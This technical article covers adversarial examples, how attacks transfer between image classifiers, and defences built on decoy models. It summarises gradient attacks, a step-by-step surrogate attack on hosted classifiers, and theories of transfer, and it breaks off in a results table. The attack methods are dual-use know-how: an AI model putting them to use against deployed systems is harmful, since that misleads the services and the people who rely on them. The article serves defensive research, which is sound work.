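# Adversarial transferability between machine-learning models and decoy-model defences

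## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and decoys

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. In one large family of attacks, the attacker alters the model's input but not the model itself. A small change to the pixels of an image or the words of a message can make the model give a wrong answer, although a person might notice nothing odd. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

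An adversarial example made to fool one model often fools others, including models with a different design or training data. Researchers call this transfer, or transferability. An attacker therefore doesn't need to see inside the model they want to fool (the real model). They can develop the attack on a stand-in of their own (a surrogate model), then use the attack on the real model.

Some defenders give attackers a decoy model to practise on, and try to design it so that whatever the attackers find there either fails against the real model or exposes them. But a decoy similar enough to the real model to convince an attacker may also share its weaknesses.

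### Making an adversarial example

Adversarial attacks are older than modern neural networks. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters back to 2004. That same year, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one learned spam filter could be used to find words that would get a message past another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep networks were also vulnerable, since barely visible changes to images could make image classifiers fail, and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

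The usual definition today treats the attack as an optimisation problem. Take a model with parameters θ, an input x with correct label y, and a loss L(θ, x, y), the number that training pushes down and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ, no larger than a budget ε, that raises the loss the most:

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this form. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), gives a more general one, in which any measure of the gap between the outputs before and after the change can replace the loss. For images, the size of δ is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour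 photographs, and up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The MNIST limit is large, but the digits are practically black and white, so people can still read them.

Text has no such natural ε, since words change in whole steps. Attackers often write an entirely new prompt to jailbreak a chatbot, that is, to get the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

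Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to solve the problem approximately in one step. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, the attacker's best move would be to change every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

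x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, so hundreds or thousands of small input changes, each of size ε, add up to a large change in the output. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%.

Real losses curve, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many shorter steps of size α and corrects its position after each:

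xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π moves the point back to the nearest one within ε of the original image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### What the attacker can see and what they want

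Both methods need the gradient, which the attacker computes from the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters has white-box access, a term NIST uses for full knowledge of the system, including any defence. An attacker who designs the attack around a known defence is called an adaptive attacker. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, which may be bare labels or include confidence scores. Intermediate cases include knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attackers can also search for an adversarial example using only the answers, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries. Those queries reach the defender's servers, whereas an attack prepared on a surrogate may need far fewer, or none until the last step.

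Transferred attacks were weaker than white-box attacks in Mądry and colleagues' tests of a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD with white-box access cut that to 50.0%. When they computed the same attack on a separately trained copy of the hardened network, accuracy fell only to 64.2%, and an attack computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images left it at 86.0%. How well an attack transfers depends on the pair of models, though this target was unusually resistant to begin with.

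Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong answer the attacker has chosen. In one targeted attack, Szegedy and colleagues altered assorted photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. For transfer, researchers measure it on a model other than the one used to produce the attack.

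### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST to test whether adversarial examples are specific to one network, as they might be if they came from its random starting weights. They first varied the design of the network. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a smaller network of the same kind 20.3% of the time. A linear classifier misclassified 38.2% of them, compared with 6.7% of the unaltered images. A classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, misclassified only 2.7%.

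Szegedy and colleagues then varied the data by splitting the 60,000 training images into two halves and training networks on each. Examples made on a network from one half fooled a network of the same design from the other half 5.9% of the time, while random noise of about the same size caused 2.4% errors. The effect was weak, but their attack, unlike the formula above, looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, so the examples only just crossed the first network's decision boundary. When they increased the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 (the typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1), the success rate on the second network rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7% errors.

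These networks were tiny, and the percentages do not apply to current models. The results still matter for decoys because training the two networks on separate data did not give them separate weaknesses, and a low transfer rate at one perturbation size did not guarantee a low rate at a larger one.

### The surrogate attack

An attacker following that recipe still needed a large labelled training set. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed the requirement by letting the real model do the labelling. Their attacker sees only the label that the real model returns. The attack, for a digit classifier, goes as follows:

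1. Collect a small seed set, about ten images of each digit.
2. Send the images to the real model and record the labels.
3. Train a surrogate on those images and labels, using any architecture suited to the kind of input.
4. Make new images by shifting each existing one a small step in the direction in which the surrogate's output for its label changes fastest. Go back to step 2 with the enlarged set.
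5. After a few rounds, run the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate and send the results to the real model.

The fourth step determines which inputs are queried. Papernot and colleagues had tried using random noise as the extra inputs, but the surrogates learned nothing useful. Shifting images along the surrogate's sensitive directions produces inputs in regions where the answer is changing, which is where the surrogate most needs to match the real model. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds require 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Extending only a random sample in the later rounds reduced the six-round total to 2,000. The first four steps amount to a rough form of model extraction (copying a model through its answers), which has its own defences.

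Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers online. MetaMind had trained the classifier automatically on 50,000 MNIST images, and its accuracy was 94.97%. With ε = 0.3, the classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from a surrogate that had started from 150 MNIST test images. It misclassified 78.72% when the surrogate had started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. They repeated the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, with both neural networks and logistic regression (a simple linear method) as surrogates.

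| Queries to the real model | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (sampled) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

*Share of adversarial examples that the hosted model misclassified, from Papernot and colleagues.*

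These rates are now of historical interest. Papernot and colleagues set up every hosted target on their own accounts, used a digit-recognition task and allowed large perturbations. They still showed that an attacker could fool a model on someone else's servers without knowing its design.

The surrogates were also mediocre. The two used against MetaMind classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly. On a traffic-sign task, a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy produced attacks that transferred as well as, or better than, those from surrogates with 71.42%. Since a rough copy was enough for attacks to transfer, making a decoy somewhat unlike the real model may not make it safe.

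Hiding the gradient did not help either. Papernot and colleagues hardened a model against perturbations of 0.15 and attacked it with perturbations of 0.3. The white-box attack succeeded 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for the attack prepared on a surrogate. Training had flattened the gradient around ordinary inputs but left many of the weaknesses in place, and attackers could find them using the surrogate's gradient. Hardening the model at 0.3 reduced the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.31%.

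### From honeypots to decoy models

Computer security has long used bait. NIST defines a *honeypot* as a system, or part of one, designed to attract intruders. A 1976 US federal standard used the term *entrapment* for planting apparent flaws in a system to detect break-ins or confuse intruders. In 1991 Bill Cheswick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories confined a hacker to a sealed-off computer environment and watched the intruder for several months. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack and defence techniques, decoy systems can be used to study intruders, raise an alarm and make reconnaissance more work for them.

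Decoys help detect attackers because ordinary users have no reason to access them. According to MITRE's *Decoy Object* entry, a decoy typically has no legitimate business purpose, so the defender should log and analyse any contact with it. A public machine-learning service loses much of this advantage because customers and attackers use the same interface and a surrogate attack begins with ordinary images.

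Honeypots vary in realism. A simple one imitates a few services and costs little to run. An elaborate one runs real services and is harder to tell from a production machine, but it costs more, and intruders can sometimes use it to reach the production network. Decoy models have a similar problem, because adversarial examples crafted against a decoy can transfer to the production model.

A defender can put a decoy in three places in a machine-learning system: beside the real model, in front of it, or inside it. In the first case, the defender runs a separate model and diverts suspicious requests to it, so that the attacker studies the wrong model. This needs a filter to decide which requests are suspicious, and its mistakes send honest users to the decoy. In the second case, the defender adds a network in front of the real model. An attacker who works on the combination follows gradients that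 the added network has shaped, and the defender hopes that the resulting examples will have little effect on the real model when it runs alone. In the third case, the defender deliberately trains a weakness, called a trapdoor, into the real model so that attacks converge on it and become recognisable.

A decoy, whether a separate model or a trapdoor inside the real one, must pass for the real model, and any attack found on it must either fail on the real model or trigger a detector there. To pass for the real model, a separate decoy needs high fidelity, meaning that its answers match the real model's on nearly every request. This is easier with a trapdoor because the attacker is examining the real model itself, but the defence then depends almost entirely on the detector.

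The two demands are compatible in principle, because fidelity concerns ordinary inputs and transfer concerns altered ones. Two models can agree on all ordinary photographs and still disagree on slightly altered versions of them. In practice, however, the fourth step of the surrogate attack sends altered images to the real model, and an attacker who can reach both models can try the same adversarial example on each and compare the answers. If it works on only one, the decoy has protected the real model but has also been exposed.

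The alternative is to let the attack reach the real model and detect it there, but the results have been discouraging. NIST reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that later work found detecting them to be as hard as building a model that resists them.

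## Why an attack on one model works on another

A separate decoy protects the real model only if attacks found on the decoy fail on the real model, so its designer needs to know why attacks transfer. Since 2014, researchers have proposed explanations based on the shape of the functions that models learn, the patterns in the training data and, most recently, the way networks pack information into their internal layers. These explanations are mostly compatible, but they differ on how easily two models can agree on ordinary inputs without sharing weaknesses.

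### Nearly linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has n inputs and its weights have average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε·m·n. Deep networks aren't linear overall, but designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train.

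If this is right, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point where it ends. Any direction that has a positive inner product with the loss gradient raises the loss, and a long enough step in that direction will cross the decision boundary. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so their gradients point in similar directions and one perturbation can fool several of them.

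In a small example with invented numbers, three linear models score an input with four entries and answer "yes" if the score is positive. The input is x = (0.6, 0, 1, 0) and the budget is ε = 0.5. To lower the score of surrogate w, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every entry with a positive weight and adds 0.5 to every entry with a negative weight, which gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The same procedure on a second surrogate, u, gives (0.1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

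| Model | Weights | Score on x | After the attack on w | After the attack on u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate w | (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Surrogate u | (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2) | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Real model v | (0.4, −0.5, 0.1, −0.2) | 0.34 | −0.06 | 0.24 |

The attack on w also changes the answer of the real model, v, but the attack on u does not. Both surrogates match v in the sign of three weights out of four. However, w has the wrong sign on a weight of only 0.2, while u has the wrong sign on v's largest weight, which cancels most of the attack's effect on v. The attack on u would need a budget above 1.7 to fool v.

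The table also contains a small example of a decoy. Models u and w give the same score to x and to any other input whose second and fourth entries are zero. If all ordinary inputs had this form, the two models would be indistinguishable in ordinary use, yet an attack on either barely changes the other's score. An attacker could still reveal the difference with a single query whose second entry is not zero.

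Goodfellow and colleagues tested their explanation by checking whether different models make the same mistakes. They made adversarial digits on a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near a stored centre. When the deep network and the model being compared with it both misclassified a digit, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. The linear classifier agreed more often, as expected if linearity causes shared mistakes, but Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity didn't account for all of them.

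"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested an ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. With ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on perturbations computed against all twelve networks and 87.9% on perturbations computed against just one. Retraining the real model with a new random seed is therefore a poor way to make a decoy.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

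If direction is what counts, there may be many directions that work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted them. Suppose the loss has gradient g, the attacker may move the input a distance ε, and the loss must rise by γ to change the answer. If the loss is roughly linear, the largest possible rise is ε‖g‖. The number of mutually perpendicular directions that each achieve the required rise is then

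k = (ε‖g‖ / γ)², rounded down,

and never more than the number of inputs. If a fifth of the largest rise is enough, 25 perpendicular directions work. A model that is twice as easy to fool has four times as many, which makes it more likely that two vulnerable models share some.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits, with perturbations of length up to 5. A perturbation of length 5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, they found 44.28 directions that fooled the first of two fully connected networks, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred. This reduction gives a defender limited protection, because an attacker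 needs only one direction, and random mixtures still fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

If so many directions work on both models, their decision boundaries should lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance from each test digit to the boundaries of several models along adversarial directions, along random ones, and towards the nearest digit of another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either boundary. An attacker who goes a little beyond the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the real model's as well. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw little transfer with the smallest perturbations that fooled the original model and far more when they enlarged them.

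Training the second network on adversarial examples moved its boundary, but not far. The average gap along adversarial directions grew from 0.32 to 0.63. Adding the 1.64 needed to reach the first network's boundary gives 2.27, well below the attack's length of 5. This was an early, weak form of adversarial training, so the figures provide little evidence about networks hardened by later methods.

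More recent measurements also suggest that the boundary lies close in many directions. According to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), the distance to the boundary increases smoothly from the nearest direction to the next, with most of the increase in the first few dimensions. We cannot tell from these distances whether a second model has its boundary in the same places.

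An attacker may not need a surrogate. To make models confuse 3s with 7s, Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted each digit along it by a distance of 4. The shift cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. They computed the direction from the data alone, so giving a decoy unusual weights cannot hide it.

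Tramèr and colleagues also built a case where transfer fails completely. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model (which can also use products of pixels) to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear model can't use products. After retraining, the linear model still relied on the digit's shape, while the quadratic model relied on the two changed pixels. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples worked on the other.

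Two models can thus both be highly accurate without any attack transferring between them, as a decoy defence requires. But this separation depended on a second, perfectly reliable cue that the researchers had added to every image, and they left open whether any natural dataset contains such a cue. An attacker who knew about both cues could also fool both models by combining the two perturbations.

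### Gradient alignment

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the strength of a particular attack on a particular model. Counting directions does not give this strength. In the notation used here, ĝ is the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the input x, and g is the gradient of the real model's loss ℓ.

1. An attacker who may move the input a distance ε goes straight up the surrogate's gradient: δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖.
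2. For a small step, the real model's loss at the new point is roughly ℓ(x) + δ · g.
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives the rise in the real model's loss:

Δℓ ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, and cos θ is the gradient alignment. A white-box attacker uses g itself and achieves an effect of ε‖g‖, so the alignment is the fraction of the white-box effect that the transferred attack achieves. The alignment is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If it is negative, the attack helps the real model.

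In the linear example, each model's gradient is its weight vector, up to a sign. Model w has an alignment of 0.78 with the real model, v, and model u has 0.14. A step of length 1 lowers the real model's score by 0.68 if the attacker uses v's weights, by 0.53 using w's and by 0.10 using u's. The same reasoning applies to the sign attack in the table, but with a different measure of length, so its effect on the real model is ε times the inner product of g with the signs of ĝ.

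The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out of the formula, so making a decoy's loss steeper to attract attackers does not affect transfer unless the gradient's direction also changes. The size of the real model's gradient does matter, because it sets the largest effect any small perturbation can have. Demontis and colleagues found that regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, made the real model's gradient smaller and the model harder to fool. The comparison holds only between models of the same type.

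Attacks tend to transfer better from a simpler surrogate. A flexible, weakly regularised model has a loss with many local maxima, which shift when the model is trained on a different sample of the same data. An attacker trying to increase that loss can get stuck at a local maximum that no other model has. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss that changes less from one training sample to the next, so input changes that increase its loss are more likely to increase other models' losses too.

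Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on 8s and 9s from MNIST, with 5,900 digits for the real model and a separate 5,900 for the surrogate. They trained a more and a less complex version of each type of model, including support vector machines and neural networks. Attacks from the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate data. Alignment, which can be measured with one gradient calculation per model, without running an attack, correlated with how much of the white-box damage carried over to the real model. The results were similar for Android malware, where the attacker adds features to an app instead of changing pixels.

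The attacks also fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient. One tree tested whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack changed the result by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The formula doesn't apply to a model without a gradient, but such a model can still be vulnerable to attacks made using a surrogate that has one.

According to the formula, a transferred attack can never do more damage than a white-box attack of the same length, but this assumes that the gradient at x describes the loss all the way to x + δ. Hardening had flattened the gradient of Papernot and colleagues' digit classifier only near each digit, so the surrogate attack beat the white-box attack. A measured alignment near zero therefore may not mean that transferred attacks will fail if the real model's loss curves sharply.

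### Patterns that people do not see

The alignment formula leaves open why independently trained models should have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image is, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

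E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if that remains true after an attacker has done their worst within the allowed perturbations:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model can learn to rely on a faint texture as readily as on ears and tails if the texture predicts the label equally well. Two models trained on similar data will learn to use many of the same textures, so a perturbation that makes one of these textures indicate the wrong class will affect both models.

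Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are real patterns or just quirks of a trained network:

1. Take a training image, for example a dog, and choose another class, for example cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it a cat.
3. Store it with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set and train a new classifier on the result.
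5. Test the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier recognised real images much more accurately than guessing would, both on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, it would have learned nothing useful about real cats.

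| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class always mapped to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

*Accuracy on ordinary test images, from Ilyas and colleagues.*

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog is relabelled "cat", a classifier that relied on the visible features of dogs would call ordinary dogs cats. The classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have used something else in the perturbed images that really indicates a cat. In the random version, visible features carry almost no information about the new label, though a follow-up by Gabriel Goh showed that a small amount can leak in through the perturbation itself.

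Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images they had made with ResNet-50, an image classifier. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images. This result is consistent with transfer coming from shared non-robust features, although five designs is a small sample.

This explanation suggests that attacks on a decoy trained in the usual way are likely to work on the real model too, because a decoy must be accurate to be believed, and non-robust features help make a model accurate. But a defender can influence which features a model learns. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a hardened network used. An ordinary network trained on these images became fairly resistant to attack without any adversarial training. The luring network,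 a decoy that sits in front of the real model, is meant to learn useful features that the real model doesn't use.

Not every adversarial example fits this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately made adversarial examples that did not transfer and found that a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights, and distinguishes them from attacks that add or remove features of the data. Bugs would be the ideal weakness for a decoy, provided that attackers found them before finding the shared features.

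### Limits on transfer

*TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) showed that training two models so that their gradients are perpendicular is not enough on its own to give them separate weaknesses. Its proofs also use smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance between two inputs, so a large β allows the loss to curve sharply.

For a targeted attack, they proved an upper limit on the probability that both models, F and G, classify the original input correctly and then give the attacker's chosen wrong answer:

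P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

The numerator is the sum of the two models' average losses on ordinary inputs. In the denominator, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack, B is the maximum length of the gradients, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any input and label. The limit holds only when the denominator is positive.

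The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. A perturbation that must raise or lower both losses works best when it bisects that angle. If the gradients are perpendicular, this perturbation still has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Perpendicular gradients are therefore a much better defence against an attacker who knows only one model than against one who knows both.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of curvature. Suppose the two average losses are 0.05 each, with ℓ_min = 5, ε = 1 and B = 2. With β = 0.5, the limit is 20% for identical gradients and about 9% for perpendicular ones. With β = 1.5, the limit for perpendicular gradients exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. The same step can cross two decision boundaries that zigzag closely around each other, even if their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

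The lower limit has the form C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the lowest similarity at any input. C is larger when the attack works well on the surrogate and both models make few ordinary errors. If β grows, C falls and k rises, which weakens the guarantee. Transfer between smoother models therefore depends more closely on gradient alignment, whether alignment is high or low. This fits the finding of Demontis and colleagues that smooth surrogates help attackers, because ordinary training also tends to align gradients. A decoy designer would need smooth models with perpendicular gradients, which ordinary training doesn't produce.

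Both limits use the most extreme similarity over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure for a large network. They are more useful for guiding training than for predicting a transfer rate.

Yang and colleagues applied that guidance to ensembles, which resist attack better if their members don't share weaknesses. They compared training that only pushed the members' gradients apart with training that also smoothed each model over a neighbourhood of every image. On CIFAR-10, the unsmoothed ensemble classified 56.1% of images correctly under the single-step gradient sign attack with ε = 0.02. Under a 50-step attack with ε = 0.01, it got none right, while the smoothed ensemble got 50.5%. Pushing gradients apart evidently hid the weaknesses from the single-step attack but didn't remove them. The smoothed ensemble's improvement can't be credited entirely to lower transfer, because smoothing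 also makes each member harder to fool on its own.

### Features in superposition

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause inside the network. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. An image classifier such as ResNet-18, for example, chooses among 1,000 classes using only 512 numbers. The features can't all be perpendicular to one another, so the network gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

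aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Interference between features adds up across the active ones. It usually stays small because ordinary inputs activate few features at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that natural data never contains, until the interference changes the model's answer.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in tiny networks that they could analyse exactly. Each input held evidence for several classes, and the network had to name the class with the most evidence after squeezing the input through a narrow layer. Their theory gives the best perturbation in closed form, and the perturbations that PGD (the multi-step gradient attack) found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When they made the narrow layer as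 wide as the number of classes, which removed the superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

With the same task and network design, the transfer rate depended on how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing inputs so that they tended to appear together raised the rate to 33%. A stronger pattern that linked all the classes in a ring made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

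Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating a network's internal features does not change the best attack on the input, because the overlaps between features determine that attack and rotation preserves them. Two models can therefore have very different internal activations and still be vulnerable to the same best attack.

It is less certain that this explains transfer between real classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a current type of image model, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final decision. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted much of the attack's side effects on other classes (a correlation of 0.89). The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. The ten-dimensional network is much closer to one that people would use, since the two-dimensional version was only 58.7%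 accurate. Strong regularisation restored the effect without a narrow layer, apparently because it made the network use fewer of its dimensions. The patterns of overlap were similar across random seeds, which is consistent with transfer but doesn't measure it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in small models, more superposition made the models easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also studied ResNet-18 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into separate features. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, while its adversarial version activated 351. They could not test whether removing superposition would remove the adversarial examples, because nobody has a way to adjust it directly in a network of that size.

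### Agreement and dispute

Most of these explanations come down to gradient alignment. Two models have similar gradients if they are nearly linear with similar weights, learned the same non-robust features, or arranged their features in the same way. Under most of these explanations, shared weaknesses also come largely from the training data. Using different random seeds or separate samples of the same dataset is not enough to give two models different weaknesses.

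The main dispute is about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragility is a property of the pattern in the data, so any model that uses the pattern is fragile in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the output. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment in a similar way, arguing that a new classifier learns about cats from the perturbed dogs because the perturbation activates a jumble of features that are each useful by themselves. If fragility comes from the data, a decoy must do without some of the features that make the real model accurate, but if it comes from how features are arranged, a decoy could in principle use the same features and store them differently. So far, researchers have shown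 this kind of separation only in the tiny networks trained on independent inputs.

Attacks can also transfer without relying on non-robust features. Networks hardened by adversarial training depend less on these features, yet *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that they make better surrogates than ordinary networks. Perturbations crafted on hardened networks alter broad, meaningful parts of the image that most models use, while those crafted on ordinary networks tend to be more specific to one model. A decoy hardened to look like a well-defended product could therefore give attackers a better surrogate than an ordinary decoy would.

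Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on the shared input, such as text or pixels, can transfer between language models or image classifiers, while attacks on internal activations failed to transfer unless the models' internal geometries matched. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that transfer between programs that detect faked images depended mainly on how the two programs were related. Sharing the same underlying network mattered most for one attack method, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

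A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that two models are a poor match for one attack method. A decoy designer wants a poor match and can measure it directly because they hold both models. But they would have to try many attack methods, and the attacker may later train surrogates on the decoy's answers. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, consider it infeasible to map all the weaknesses a model shares with every possible surrogate. They suggest testing the model against a sample of surrogates instead, chosen using a score from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly two networks respond internally to the same inputs. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so Cox and Bunzel propose including at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 and one that scores below about 0.35.

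## How far attacks on image models transfer in practice

Researchers have measured how often attacks transfer across thousands of pairs of image models. The rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, sometimes for the same pair, because they depend heavily on how the test is set up.

### Measuring transfer

For transfer from a surrogate s to a real model t, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR(s → t) = adversarial examples from s that t misclassifies / adversarial examples tested

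Testing the attacks made on each model against every model, including itself, gives a matrix of source and target pairs. The diagonal holds the white-box results, and the other entries measure transfer. The matrix need not be symmetric, since attacks may transfer more easily from one model to another than in the reverse direction.

Studies differ on which images to count. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred attack methods on 1,000 images and counts every mistake by the target model as a success. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Counting every mistake can make a weak attack look effective. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, even the weakest attacks had a success rate of about 40% against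 an adversarially trained model. Most of these successes were probably mistakes that the model makes without an attack, since all but one of the targeted attacks succeeded against it less than 1% of the time.

The attack method matters even more. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on a vision transformer (ViT), changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale. A plain multi-step gradient attack, close to PGD, fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but the transformer only 7.5%. Adding momentum, which smooths the direction of the steps, raised the success rate on the transformer to 14.5%. The best method, OPS, reached 90.6% with the same models and pixel limit. The plain attack exploits details peculiar to ResNet-50. Many newer methods average the gradient over altered copies of the image, so the changes they make tend to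 depend less on such details, but these methods need more computation.

Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack can succeed by moving the image across any nearby decision boundary, while a targeted attack must move it into the region that the second model assigns to one particular class.

| Attack method | VGG-16, any wrong answer | VGG-16, chosen answer | ViT, any wrong answer | ViT, chosen answer |
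|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
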